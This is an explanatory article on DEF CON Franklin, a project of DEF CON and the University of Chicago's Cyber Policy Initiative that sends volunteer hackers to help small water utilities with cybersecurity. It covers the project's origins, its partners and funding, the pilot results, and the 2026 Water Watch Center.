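# DEF CON Franklin: its founding in 2024 and its partnership with the University of Chicago's Harris School

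## Why and how DEF CON Franklin was launched in August 2024

DEF CON Franklin is a joint project of DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas, and the Cyber Policy Initiative at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. Jeff Moss, the conference's founder, and Jake Braun, the initiative's director, announced it in August 2024. Franklin sends volunteer hackers to public services that cannot pay for security staff, starting with small water utilities. It also turns research from the conference into advice for policymakers, published in a yearly report called the *Hackers' Almanack*.

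### DEF CON, Moss and Braun

Moss founded DEF CON in 1993, and it now draws tens of thousands of people every summer. Its visitors use the word "hacker" to mean someone who takes systems apart to find out how they work and where they fail. In Scientific American's *The hackers protecting America's water supply*, Eric Geller, a reporter on federal cybersecurity policy, said that many attendees hold mid-level or senior security jobs at companies, while others are enthusiasts with day jobs elsewhere. He added that hospitals and town governments have begun to send people too.

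Much of the conference happens in villages, themed areas that volunteers run, each with its own talks and equipment to attack. Adam Shostack, a security consultant who wrote the introduction to DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, also counted more than twenty official contests. One, sponsored by the US Space Force, targeted a real satellite in orbit. Anyone who makes a claim at DEF CON has to demonstrate it, and Shostack concedes that outsiders may find the crowd rude about this.

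Moss had worked with the federal government long before Franklin, as Braun recounted in 2026 on the Forcepoint podcast episode *Bridging Hackers and Government*. In about 2009, Braun was the White House liaison to the Department of Homeland Security, and his job included filling the department's advisory boards. The secretary, Janet Napolitano, wanted someone under fifty and someone who knew about cybersecurity. A researcher came back with a photograph of Moss in a black DEF CON T-shirt. When Moss got the call, he assumed the government wanted cheaper conference badges. The department's lawyers objected to having a hacker on an official board, but Napolitano asked whether Moss had broken any law and, when told he had not, instructed them to appoint him. Moss, who has a degree in criminal justice, later co-chaired several committees.

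Braun came to the subject from politics. He studied philosophy, worked for newspapers in Illinois and Taiwan and served on five presidential campaigns, according to *Jacob Braun*, his official biography from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy. After his time as liaison, he consulted for Homeland Security for two years and designed a programme to modernise its cybersecurity workforce. He was the first director of the Cyber Policy Initiative from 2018 to 2021, then returned to the department under President Biden. In May 2023 he moved to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, as a senior adviser, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He later became acting Principal Deputy National Cyber Director, the office's second-in-command. He stepped down on 28 June 2024, MeriTalk reported, six weeks before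 he announced Franklin at DEF CON.

### The precedent of the Voting Village

Braun had already tried the idea on elections. In 2017 he, Harri Hursti, Matt Blaze and Maggie MacAlpine founded the Voting Machine Hacking Village, or Voting Village, at DEF CON. The year before, Russian hackers had broken into American election systems and copied data from voter registration databases. No evidence emerged that they had changed any votes, and many people in the election industry still insisted that nobody could hack their equipment. So the founders bought voting machines and let conference attendees try to hack them. In *Cybersecurity*, a 2026 Vegas PBS television interview, Braun said the village had yet to find a machine it could not hack.

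The founders wrote a report on the results in each of the first few years, and Braun says the Almanack grew out of those reports. They also quietly recruited volunteers at DEF CON to give election officials free technical help. Officials paid their own way to Las Vegas and met hackers in back rooms, because none of them wanted to admit to having been there. Braun gives no numbers for these meetings, and people who came in secret have little reason to confirm them. He concluded that hackers would work for free and that public servants would accept the help if somebody arranged it.

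Braun credits the village with helping to free about half a billion dollars for voting equipment in 2018, but he says other groups also pushed for the money, and DEF CON's contribution is hard to separate from theirs. He regards the wide move to paper ballots since then as probably the most important improvement. Water is harder in one respect, because volunteers work on equipment that is supplying a town's drinking water, while a voting machine at the village in Las Vegas can break without harming anyone.

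### Why water came first

Braun left the White House worried about Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese state-backed hackers broke into American infrastructure and quietly stayed there. American officials believe the hackers are preparing to cut off power or water during a conflict, most likely over Taiwan. Braun and his colleagues had spent a great deal of time on the threat to water, but most of it went to utilities that supply military bases, he explained in *Cyber volunteer task force aimed at staving off attacks on water utilities* (2024), a press release from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy. By his count, there were some 49,000 other water utilities.

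Hackers had already attacked small communities. In November 2023 an Iranian-backed group hacked into a booster station in Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh, and took over the equipment that controlled a group of pumps before an alarm alerted anyone. In the first months of 2024 Russian hacktivists targeted three rural towns in Texas. The firewall at one of them, Hale Center, recorded 37,000 attacks in four days. In Muleshoe the intruders made the water system overflow, and officials had to stop the flow by hand.

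Water utilities are easy targets because most are tiny. Of roughly 50,000 community water systems, meaning utilities that supply the same residents all year, about 91% serve fewer than 10,000 people. Braun remembers one where the person in charge of the water also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. Staff at such utilities have had no reason to learn what a firewall does, and often nobody knows which pumps connect to which network. Geller adds that some of the equipment runs very old versions of Windows that can't be made much more secure. Braun compares water systems today to the power grid fifteen years ago, before the spread of smart grids forced power companies to take security seriously.

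Nearly every account of the problem cites a statistic that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, announced in May 2024. Over 70% of the water systems it had inspected did not fully comply with requirements in the Safe Drinking Water Act, and some of those had critical weaknesses, such as unchanged default passwords. The provision in question, as MeriTalk explained, requires a utility to assess its risks and write an emergency plan, and it applies only to systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Other accounts described the finding more broadly. Fortune (2024) reported that the systems violated standards meant to prevent breaches, and the Harris School's press release said they failed to meet "common cybersecurity standards".

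A utility could therefore be counted in the 70% just for lacking a document, and the requirement doesn't cover the smallest utilities, which have the least help. The number is decent evidence that many utilities had not done the initial preparation, but it is a poor guide to how many an attacker could get into.

Before DEF CON Franklin launched, the federal government tried to make cybersecurity checks of public water systems mandatory. On 3 March 2023, the EPA issued a memorandum to the states, which audit these systems periodically in sanitary surveys. The agency argued that existing regulations already required the surveys to cover the cybersecurity of operational technology, the computers and controllers that run pumps and valves. *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys* (2023), from the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators (ASDWA),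 reports that a federal appeals court suspended the memorandum on 12 July and that the EPA withdrew it in October.

The lawsuit was mainly about procedure. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa argued that the EPA had written a new rule and labelled it an interpretation of an old one, which let the agency skip the public notice that a new rule requires, according to NACWA (2023), an association of wastewater utilities that also opposed the memorandum. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023) also objected that the mandate would have raised water prices in small towns. Some later press accounts say that governors sued, but the EPA named the three states' attorneys general, The Record reported. After withdrawing the memorandum, the agency still encouraged states to review cybersecurity voluntarily, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

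The American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), which represents small utilities, joined the states in court. The NRWA's chief executive, Matthew Holmes, welcomed the court's decision in a statement that AWWA published. He said he supported better cybersecurity in small communities, but that enforcing this regulation was "not the best way to help small and rural systems". The next year the NRWA became Franklin's partner and gave it access to the utilities. Holmes's position was at least consistent, even if a cynic would see an industry that fought off an obligation and then accepted free help. An inspector who finds a default password leaves a small utility with a bad report and nobody to fix the problem, whereas a volunteer can change the password.

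### The launch at DEF CON 32

Braun presented Franklin in a twenty-minute slot at 6 p.m. on 9 August 2024. *DEF CON Franklin Project* (2024), the programme entry kept in InfoconDB's archive of conference talks, describes the policy work first. Franklin would "infuse research from the hacker community into national security and foreign policy debates" and bring the best work from the villages to policymakers around the world. Members of the community could also, "aside from policy work", volunteer directly with critical infrastructure that lacks resources.

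The press reversed this order. Friedman (2024), in *Def Con project launches 'cyber-volunteer' initiative*, and Security Boulevard's *DEF CON Calls for Cybersecurity Volunteers to Defend Critical Infrastructure* both led with the volunteers, presumably because hackers protecting a water utility make a better news story than an annual report. But the project included both tasks from the start, the Almanack for policymakers and what it calls its Cyber Volunteer Task Force for everyone else.

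Braun told Security Boulevard that the volunteers would begin with the 50,000 or so water utilities and move on to other services later. That October, GovFresh's *DEF CON Franklin to hold inaugural town meeting* (2024) quoted the project's statement that help would go to "communities that are at gravest risk and least protected from growing attacks". School districts, which were also on the list, fit this description because criminals had been shutting down classrooms with ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The country has around 120,000 public and private schools. Nobody at the launch could say how many volunteers the whole project would need. Moss conceded that it might be ambitious but thought the lessons from it would justify the effort.

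Braun was less worried about the supply of hackers. "They just need a venue to do it," he told CyberScoop in *How Benjamin Franklin is inspiring defenders to protect critical infrastructure*.

Others had reached similar conclusions that summer. In the same week, at BSides, a smaller security conference in Las Vegas, Josh Corman announced UnDisruptable27. Corman had been chief strategist of the Covid task force at the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the "27" refers to the year by which Xi Jinping wants China to be able to seize Taiwan. The philanthropy of Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, gave the pilot $700,000 and also paid for Franklin. *IST unveils new project, engages with White House at "Hacker Summer Camp"* (2024), from the project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, described a campaign of community awareness and "creative arts solutions", with a first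 focus on water and emergency medical care. Corman wanted to prepare people for losing their water supply, while Braun wanted to send volunteers to fix the equipment that controls it. Michael Razeeq, a researcher on state cyber corps at the think tank New America, told CyberScoop that an ecosystem of cyber volunteering was springing up. A few weeks earlier, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike had grounded flights around the world. It was an accident, but it made it easier to argue for this kind of help.

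### The name

Each task is modeled on Benjamin Franklin's work. The Almanack follows *Poor Richard's Almanack*, his yearly booklet, which mixed practical information on crops and weather with comment on the issues of the day. Braun writes in the foreword to the first Hackers' Almanack that he wanted the same mixture of technical knowledge and public argument. The volunteer effort is modeled on the fire company that Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia, usually described as "America's first volunteer fire department".

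The Union Fire Company's founding articles are dated 7 December 1736. Six years earlier, a fire on Fishbourne's Wharf had done £5,000 of damage and nearly destroyed Philadelphia. Press accounts disagree about when the company was founded. The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector* puts it in the late 1700s, decades too late.

The claim that the company was the first is shakier. Under its articles, at most twenty-five men agreed to save one another's belongings, but they promised nothing to strangers. Each kept two leather buckets and four linen bags at his own expense, and paid five shillings for every one missing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Founding Father Ben Franklin also founded America's first volunteer fire department* (2026) says that they copied the arrangement from mutual aid societies in Boston. A letter that Benjamin Franklin published in 1734 or 1735 even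 lists places that already had fire companies, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Benjamin Franklin, Fireman* (2022). The Inquirer bases its claim on a vote in 1742 to help any Philadelphian whose house was burning. It wrote the article for a city festival of Philadelphian firsts, so it is probably generous to the company. The safest claim is that by 1742 the company may have been the first in America to put out fires for a whole town without pay.

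### How far the comparison with firefighting holds

Braun sees the fire company as a precedent for using volunteers. He told CyberScoop that it took a hundred years for any American town to get a professional fire department, and that it will take another hundred for small water utilities to get professional cybersecurity staff. Until then, he argues, volunteers have to do the work.

His history is sound, and if anything he is too optimistic. The historian Mark Tebeau, in an encyclopedia essay republished by Gale, dates Cincinnati's professional department to 1853, 117 years after the Union Fire Company was founded. Philadelphia's paid department went into service on 15 March 1871, according to Penn Libraries. Even in 1917, about 40% of firemen in cities of 30,000 to 300,000 people were volunteers.

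But the change to paid firefighters took pressure as well as time. In Tebeau's account, fire insurers were making their own business more methodical in the 1850s and urged cities to do the same with fire protection by putting departments under city government, replacing hand pumps with steam engines, and paying the crews. Volunteers often led the change themselves. If water utilities follow the same pattern, how long they wait depends on whether anyone with money or authority starts to push. The EPA tried in 2023, but its attempt lasted seven months. However, a security firm doesn't have to be nearby as a fire engine does, and it can watch a hundred small networks from one room. A village might therefore get decent protection much sooner than Braun's century without ever employing its own specialist.

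The comparison with firefighting is weakest on the nature of the threat. A fire starts in one place, everyone can see it, and neighbours come to help partly because their own houses could burn next. An attacker, unlike a fire, chooses targets, and one who learns the default password of a popular controller can try it on every utility that owns one in the same night. Volt Typhoon's intruders gave no visible sign of their presence. People in Philadelphia already knew that fire was dangerous, but small utilities find it hard to believe in a threat they can't see. Braun says they keep asking him why the Chinese would care about them.

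Trust is a problem in both cases. The volunteer firefighters of 1736 posted two members at the door of a burning house to keep suspicious people out. A water utility that gives its passwords to a hacker it doesn't know has no easy way to check what that person does in its systems. Unlike the firefighters, DEF CON Franklin's volunteers mostly come before anything has gone wrong, to change passwords and list equipment. This fits Benjamin Franklin's line about an ounce of prevention, which was originally advice on fires.

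A town without paid firemen in 1750 faced much the same risk of fire each year and could muddle through, but Braun thinks that water utilities do not have time to do so. "We don't have 10 years to scale this thing up," he told The Record in August 2025, a year after he had spoken of a hundred years. He added that security of this kind is the government's job and that volunteers are "not the end solution".

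## How DEF CON, the Harris School and their partners divide the work

Braun could probably launch Franklin so soon after leaving the White House because the Harris School already had an organisation he could use. The school had also worked with DEF CON since 2017.

### From election training to water utilities

In December 2017, a few months after the first Voting Village, the conference and the school held an event in Chicago on election security. According to DEF CON's *Cook County Official Joins Cyber, DHS and National Security Leaders to Unveil* (2017), Cook County's director of elections, Noah Praetz, released a plan there for protecting voting systems. Braun, who hosted the event, was both a lecturer at the university and a representative of the village.

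The Harris School founded the Cyber Policy Initiative (CPI) in 2018 and made Braun its executive director. The University of Chicago announced that CPI would do research, teach graduate courses and build a database of quantitative knowledge about cybersecurity. It would also advise governments, assess weaknesses in election systems around the world and train working professionals. Its faculty advisers were three Harris professors who studied political violence, elections and conflict. The outside advisers included a former US ambassador to NATO and a former under secretary of Homeland Security. Most of the advisers were policy specialists, so CPI had to look elsewhere for people with technical skills such as taking apart voting machines.

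Its first collaboration was therefore with DEF CON. The two offered free cybersecurity training to state and local election administrators in the Voting Village at DEF CON 26, from 9 to 12 August 2018. The next summer CPI got $50,000 for six months' work around DEF CON 27, according to *University of Chicago* (2019), the Hewlett Foundation's page on the grant. The money was for bringing hackers and policymakers together and then turning the results into information that officials could use, which is close to the purpose of the Almanack five years later.

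The volunteer task force also had a trial run in 2020, when the pandemic kept DEF CON from meeting in person. CPI started the Election Cyber Surge, which matched security professionals with local election officials. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it planned to begin with 50 vetted volunteers. The university had found them among its own contacts, and most had at least ten years' experience. An official would pick a weak area, choose a volunteer from a list and get advice by phone, text or video.

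Maya Worman, who had worked at Homeland Security and then on New York City's cybersecurity, led the surge. In StateScoop's *Why a think tank is connecting cybersecurity volunteers with election officials*, she said she thought CPI had wanted someone from the municipal side to make introductions and build trust. She also pointed out that "organizing volunteers is not free". At Franklin, a national association now makes the introductions that Worman made herself, and Craig Newmark Philanthropies pays for the organising. Dark Reading also listed Craig Newmark Philanthropies among the surge's supporters, along with Microsoft.

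CPI's stated aims no longer mention elections by name. The programme's page, the Harris School of Public Policy's *Cyber Policy Initiative*, lists four: publishing the Almanack, co-managing the volunteer task force, helping governments with cybersecurity and workforce strategies, and researching policy on AI and other current issues. The first two are part of Franklin.

### Who supplies what

Franklin recruits its volunteers from DEF CON's community of hackers, and the Almanack draws on the research these hackers present at the conference. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *First water utilities take volunteer cyber help* (2024), Moss called the project DEF CON's first attempt to "turn a single weekend of people together into doing good things year round".

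Franklin still makes its main announcements at the annual DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. The project launched there in 2024, announced a larger programme in 2025 and returned in 2026 with the Water Watch Center, which offers small utilities professional monitoring. The other partners also go to the conference for advice. In 2025, John DeGour and Charles Stephens of the NRWA met DEF CON groups that specialise in industrial control systems and in government policy. DeGour told Cybersecurity Dive that their input was helping to shape a planned security service for small utilities.

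The university does much of the office work. It employs the programme director, its graduate students volunteer on the Almanack, and the school provides research resources for the Almanack. The University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative (CPI) maintains the DEF CON Franklin website and handles at least some of the publicity. *Hunting Viruses in Your Water System* (2026), the press release on the Water Watch Center, went out under CPI's name, although the NRWA runs the centre.

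The NRWA brings the trust of people who run small water systems, which neither hackers nor professors could have gained quickly. Its state affiliates have more than 31,000 utilities as members and already train their staff. Braun told Forcepoint that the water industry, much like hacking, has its own language and conferences, and that people in it are suspicious of strangers. He called the NRWA "our Sherpa". DeGour said that utilities do not know the security experts, and that the experts often "don't speak rural water". The association finds the utilities, vouches for the volunteers and advises them on where they can do the most good.

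DEF CON Franklin's money has come mainly from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, but nobody has published the amount. In the first Almanack, Franklin thanked Newmark for a "generous grant", and accounts of the Water Watch Center mention seed money. IT Brew's *Craigslist's Craig Newmark pledges an additional $200 million in cybersecurity donations* (2024) puts his pledges for cybersecurity since September 2024 at $300 million, with a large share for volunteers who defend infrastructure. Franklin's share of that is unknown. The $700,000 he gave to the UnDisruptable27 pilot is a better, but still rough, indication of the scale.

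Newmark seems to care most about the water work. When the second Almanack came out, the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) published comments from him, Moss and Braun. Newmark started with attacks on water systems, while Moss talked about policymakers who could not keep up with hackers' discoveries and Braun talked about a roadmap for policy.

Other organisations have joined since, but their roles are less clear. DEF CON Franklin's *Hackers and Industry Mobilize to Defend U.S. Water Systems* (2025) credits Newmark "among others" for funding and lists new partners such as Aspen Digital, UnDisruptable27 and the American Water Works Association, but doesn't explain what most of them contribute. A year later, HSToday's *Water Watch Center Launched to Defend Utilities Against Foreign Hacks* reported that several philanthropic and government organisations were supporting the new centre.

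### The people, and the town hall of October 2024

Franklin scheduled its first town hall, an online meeting to start the volunteer projects, for the evening of 7 October 2024. The agenda that GovFresh published shows how the partners had divided the work by then. Paul Chang, the programme director, would introduce the meeting. Moss and Braun were both billed as founders of Franklin; Moss would give the opening remarks and Braun would explain the background. DeGour would explain "How We Will Function".

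DeGour, a regulatory specialist from a water association, was scheduled to tell a meeting of hackers how their own project would run. This makes sense if the NRWA controls access to the utilities, since volunteers can only work on terms that a utility accepts. Neither Newmark's philanthropy nor the Harris faculty advisers had a slot at the meeting.

The agenda listed Chang as programme director of Franklin, but the Harris School of Public Policy's *Paul Chang* gives him the same title at CPI. Both listings seem to describe one job, and the same is probably true of Franklin's staff in general. Chang was previously a strategy analyst at the consulting firm Accenture and received a master's degree in international relations from Chicago in 2024.

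The Almanack's editor, Adam Shostack, comes from outside the University of Chicago. He is a consultant and an affiliate professor at the University of Washington, and he introduced the first edition. In *The DEF CON 33 Hackers Almanack* (2026), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he wrote that he had "again served as editor". His role gives the DEF CON community a say in the final text as well as in the research behind it.

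CPI appointed Tarah Wheeler senior fellow and board member in December 2025. She is chief security officer of TPO Group, a consultancy that deals with attacks by foreign states, and has researched AI and international conflict. According to Water Online's *Harris Cyber Policy Initiative Taps Top Hacker To Design New Security Model* (2025), her task is to direct research on a managed security service for rural water utilities. An outside provider would look after the utilities' security continuously, and many small utilities could share the cost. Braun said in the announcement that Franklin had proved volunteers would show up and that the next challenge was "sustainability".

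The NRWA had been working on the same idea since at least August 2025, when it expected to administer the service while Franklin's experts helped utilities adopt it. Wheeler's appointment suggests that the NRWA and CPI then split the job, with CPI studying how the service should work and the NRWA preparing to run it.

### What kind of body Franklin is

Published descriptions of Franklin differ on whose project it is. GovFresh's *DEF CON Franklin to host inaugural release of 'The Hackers' Almanack'* calls it a joint project of DEF CON and CPI. The Harris School's release of November 2024 presents the volunteer work as CPI's own project, "alongside" DEF CON and the NRWA. WaterISAC's *DEF CON Franklin* (2025), a notice from the water industry's centre for sharing information on threats, describes an effort by all three, and Franklin's release of August 2025 calls the NRWA a founding partner.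 The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center* calls Franklin itself "an organization". The announcement of Wheeler's appointment calls it both CPI's "flagship effort" and a joint initiative of three bodies.

Franklin's two tasks involve different sets of partners. DEF CON and CPI produce the Almanack, and the NRWA has no visible part in it. All three run the volunteer task force. This explains most of the disagreement over how many partners there are, since a journalist will count two after coming to Franklin through the Almanack but three after coming through a water utility.

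There is no evidence that Franklin has its own legal status. Its releases, its website and the school's pages mention no company, registered charity or separate governing board, and Wheeler's board seat is at CPI. This suggests that Franklin is most likely a shared name for work that existing organisations do together, with the university as its administrative home.

If so, Franklin cannot hold money, employ Chang or sign a contract, so one of the partners has to do these things. Hewlett made its 2019 grant to the University of Chicago. Newmark's money for Franklin may well go to the university too, since he supports CPI, according to the December 2025 announcement.

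### What a university host makes easier, and what it leaves exposed

Working with the Harris School probably helps in several ways. Foundations are used to giving money to universities, and a policy school has students who will spend a weekend in Las Vegas interviewing hackers. The university's name also helps, because election officials once kept quiet about going to DEF CON, while a town's water manager can more comfortably tell the council about an offer of help from the University of Chicago.

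The most obvious weakness is the dependence on Braun, who directs CPI, co-founded Franklin and is its main spokesman. CPI did survive his years in government after 2021, when he stepped down as director and, according to MeriTalk, later served as a senior adviser to CPI. But Franklin began within weeks of his return, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, and another administration could hire him again. Chang, Wheeler and DeGour could presumably keep the existing work going, but it is unclear whether they could raise money as well as he does.

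Braun is also chief executive of Cambridge Global Advisors, a national security consultancy he co-founded, according to the firm's *Jake Braun*. Nothing indicates that the firm earns money from Franklin. His role there mattered less when Franklin only gave free advice. In August 2026, however, the project announced that it would pay commercial security companies to protect utilities, so a public rule on conflicts of interest would now be worth having.

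People outside the project worry about its dependence on one main donor. In SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026), Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust said that philanthropy helps in the short run, but that towns should not have to rely on it for basic protection. Matt Hartman of Merlin Group, another security company, thought the need for donations showed how large the gap in resources still was.

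Braun more or less agrees. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Franklin had enough money for its current operations but not for tens of thousands of utilities, and that he was waiting to hear about two "massive grants". He ultimately wants the federal government to pay. Congress already funds help for rural water systems through a contract with the NRWA in the Farm Bill, the main law on agricultural policy, and Braun said it could just increase the amount.

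That contract would complicate the partnership. The NRWA would receive the money and probably control of the programme, leaving CPI as a research adviser to work it had helped to start. This might still be the best outcome for the utilities, because an association with members in every state has more influence in Congress than a hacker conference does. But it would also put a trade association in charge of publicly funded security for its own members, three years or more after it helped to defeat mandatory inspections, so somebody independent would need to check the results.

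Accountability is already unclear on a smaller scale, for example if a volunteer's bad advice stopped a town's pumps. The volunteer would have come from DEF CON through an introduction by the NRWA, and CPI helps to manage the task force. Franklin's press releases name all three as partners but do not identify which of them would be accountable to the town. CPI's advisers are unlikely to fill the role of a supervisor, because the 2018 boards were advisory and Wheeler sits on the board of the body whose research she directs.

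In August 2025, Franklin's website listed a Gmail account as its contact address. A utility manager who had just learned to distrust unexpected emails might reasonably have hesitated to write to it.

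## Recruiting volunteers, matching them with water utilities and judging the results

Within two months of its launch, Franklin had more volunteers than it could handle. About 350 people answered Braun's online call before he closed the sign-up page. "I literally didn't have enough people to manage the incoming intake of volunteers," he told Jessica Lyons of The Register. A notice on DEF CON Franklin's website dates the closure to 1 October 2024, six days before the town hall. Volunteers have so far found time for the work, though Security Boulevard had doubted that people with the right skills would, since most were already busy defending their own employers. Braun told Cybersecurity Dive in 2026 that some volunteers had stayed for two years, which he called "shocking", and that others kept asking for more utilities.

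### From sign-up to first visit

Franklin screens its volunteers for experience. Braun told The Record that, as of August 2025, every volunteer it had sent out had at least ten years in the field. Many were former government workers with security clearances, and others came from the security teams of Fortune 500 companies. The work rarely requires that much experience, since most utilities need help with default passwords and with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. But experienced volunteers are probably less likely to break something at a working water plant, and the NRWA can vouch for them more easily.

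Braun had imagined that all 50,000 utilities would sign up. The NRWA, which chooses the participating utilities, suggested a small pilot instead and asked its members who was interested. Each utility in the programme therefore trusts the association and has somebody willing to take a call from a hacker, which makes the group unusual. Its results probably look better than those from a random sample would.

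Franklin then pairs volunteers with utilities by skill and availability, according to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, and technologists brief the volunteers before they start. The help comes in three tiers, which Franklin listed on its Bluesky account, projectfranklin.bsky.social (2025):

- Tier 1 covers the basics, such as passwords and multi-factor authentication.
- Tier 2 covers an inventory of operational technology, securing accounts and defending against malware.
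- Tier 3 is continuous monitoring, plus repairs when the monitoring finds a problem.

WaterISAC explained that how far a utility goes depends on how advanced it already is. A volunteer with a day job can do most of the first two tiers in a few calls and visits. Tier 3 needs someone on duty overnight, and Franklin had no good way to provide that until 2026.

Even taking inventory is difficult because outside consultants often install equipment at a utility without recording what they did, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Volunteers map the network and help staff write a plan for responding to an attack, which almost none of the utilities had. Most volunteers leave after dealing with a few specific problems, but they stay available for later questions as what Braun calls a "phone-a-friend".

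Michigan Public's *Flushable wipes and Iran* (2025), an NPR report, describes one of these arrangements in Cavendish, Vermont, where two men run the water and wastewater plants. The volunteer, Tim Pappa, is a former FBI agent who doesn't consider himself a technical expert. He had been phoning Chris Hughes, the assistant operator, to talk through how an attacker might think. On a visit, Pappa and Forest Anderson, a Vermont water operator, covered the Wi-Fi password on the router, set up a password manager, began installing network monitoring tools and backed up important data.

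Franklin deserves only part of the credit for this. Anderson was travelling around Vermont to assess water systems for the Circuit Rider Program, a pilot funded by Congress. Cavendish also started with an advantage, because most of its control systems had never been online. Hughes and his boss enter commands by hand. But the town is starting to automate, so this was a good time to teach Hughes about passwords.

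### How many utilities Franklin has helped

Published counts of the utilities in the pilot differ. When the Harris School announced the pilot in November 2024, the NRWA had chosen six utilities in Utah, Vermont, Indiana and Oregon. Nine months later, both Lyons and Cybersecurity Dive counted five. In 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the NRWA had recruited seven. The most likely explanation is that seven utilities agreed at one time or another, six were in the pilot when it was announced and five went on to work with volunteers. This fits with Braun's statement in August 2025 that all the pilots were still going, and with five pilot utilities still being active a year later.

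By August 2026 Franklin had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states, which The Record listed as Arizona, Indiana, Oregon, Utah, Vermont, Washington and Wyoming. The best-documented case after Cavendish is in Wilder, Idaho, which isn't in a listed state, so either the list is incomplete or the number should be eight.

The Record also put the number of recruits at 450, up from 350 a year before, presumably because Franklin has added people since it closed the first round. On these figures, only about 6% of the volunteers have ever gone to a utility, so Franklin is clearly not short of hackers.

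Twenty-one utilities are about 0.04% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems. Franklin added about one a month, and at that pace it would need some 4,000 years to reach them all. That projection is a little unfair because the programme started small on purpose, but Braun had recognised the problem by August 2025, when he told The Record that he was looking for technology to speed things up "as opposed to just the humans".

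Only six of the 21 utilities were still working with Franklin in August 2026. Five of those six came from the pilot, so nearly all the utilities that joined later had already finished or dropped out. Braun says most engagements were short by design and some utilities dropped out, but he gives no figures for either group.

All 21 are water utilities. In November 2024 the Harris School still said the task force would start with water and school districts, and Franklin's website continued to list helping school districts as an aim. There is no sign that Franklin has helped one. Braun has since become interested in the water utilities that supply cooling water to AI data centres, because he expects both foreign governments and criminals to target them. Helping these utilities would move Franklin somewhat away from the "least protected" communities of its launch, since a utility that supplies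 a data centre has at least one customer that could afford to pay for security.

### Wilder, Idaho

Wilder has about 1,500 people. Chelsie Johnson, its superintendent of public works, told Cybersecurity Dive that the city could never pay a ransom if hackers took over its system. The Franklin volunteer David Armstrong met her a few times and outlined steps to improve security. Johnson carried them out herself, and Armstrong said that she "knocked it out of the park". This arrangement seems good because she now knows how to repeat the work and an outsider doesn't have to hold the city's passwords.

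Every few months Johnson meets her counterparts from other small cities nearby. She showed them how to set up multi-factor authentication, and she plans to explain passkeys, which replace a password with a key stored on a phone or computer. If other operators also teach their peers, Franklin's count of 21 leaves out some of the places it has helped.

Johnson called the help "a huge blessing to our city", and Geller told Scientific American that the town now had some peace of mind. But both liked the programme, and their comments don't show how much harder Wilder is to hack. A before-and-after test at every utility would be more convincing, and Franklin has plenty of idle volunteers who know how to run one.

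### What goes wrong

Operators are reluctant to let a stranger use their computers. The NRWA's introduction helps, but it doesn't persuade a small town that anybody would attack it. Braun can now cite a case in Utah, where one of his volunteers dealt with a Chinese phishing attack (a message meant to trick the reader into giving up a password) on a utility employee.

Volunteers and utilities also arrive with the wrong expectations. Volunteers from large companies plan changes that a town with two employees could not make. Geller said some utilities believed they were already secure and asked the volunteers to test them. The volunteers had to suggest fixing the basics first so that the test would be useful. Franklin now prepares both sides before they meet.

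Franklin has less control over utilities that run out of time. Some dropped out to deal with lead pipes or PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and Braun says he is glad they are dealing with those problems. That seems reasonable, since lead in the water is certain to harm people and a cyberattack may never happen. Johnson also finds it hard to run a city with a staff of two or three. Even good advice from a volunteer gives such a small staff more to do.

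In August 2025 Franklin planned to grow by collecting tools that security companies would give away. Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, was among the first to offer them. The NRWA was to run a pilot with five to ten utilities. Franklin also studied the free offers that utilities were already getting and found that most were useless to them. Braun calls offers that require other spending "free like a puppy". One company would give away software licences, but only to a utility that first bought an expensive device. Another offered free monitoring, but only an expensive consultant could interpret the results.

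Franklin shared the study only with Cybersecurity Dive, so outsiders can't check how many offers it covered or how it judged them. The finding is easy to believe, though, and it relieved utilities that had been under pressure to explain why they kept turning down free help. It also undermined Franklin's own plan, because if the main expense is the person who reads the alerts, somebody has to pay that person.

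### The July 2026 attacks and the Water Watch Center

In the last week of July 2026, hackers targeted more than thirty municipal water systems in Minnesota. Utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to the FBI from 27 July onwards, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. Officials suspected Iran but had not confirmed its involvement when SiliconANGLE reported on the attacks in August. By October, hackers had breached more than 100 utilities, according to Greig's *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (2026).

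Geller told Scientific American that in many cases the hackers found a device that anyone could reach from the internet and that still had its default password. Changing default passwords is the first thing a Franklin volunteer does. The attacks therefore made a strong case for the project, and also showed how few places it had reached.

On 7 August, at DEF CON 34, Franklin and the NRWA announced that they would pay for managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which an outside firm watches a network for attacks and helps to deal with them. Any utility that serves fewer than 10,000 people can get the service free. The five providers are Defendify, L1 Secure, Legato Security, Rapid7 and Sentinel Technologies. Channel Dive classes only three of them as MDR vendors. Legato is a more general security provider, and Sentinel resells other companies' products with added services. Braun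 chose firms that already had water utilities as customers, and he wants to compare their approaches.

Cybersecurity Dive described how the service works. A volunteer first connects the utility to it. Braun says this step turned out to be one of the most expensive, so using volunteers saves money. The firm then monitors the network with its software. If it detects a weakness or a possible attack, it alerts the utility and sends a report, and the utility either fixes the problem itself or asks for a volunteer. The firms also send what they learn about attackers to the NRWA's Water Watch Center, which plans to remove identifying details and pass the information to WaterISAC so that other towns can be warned.

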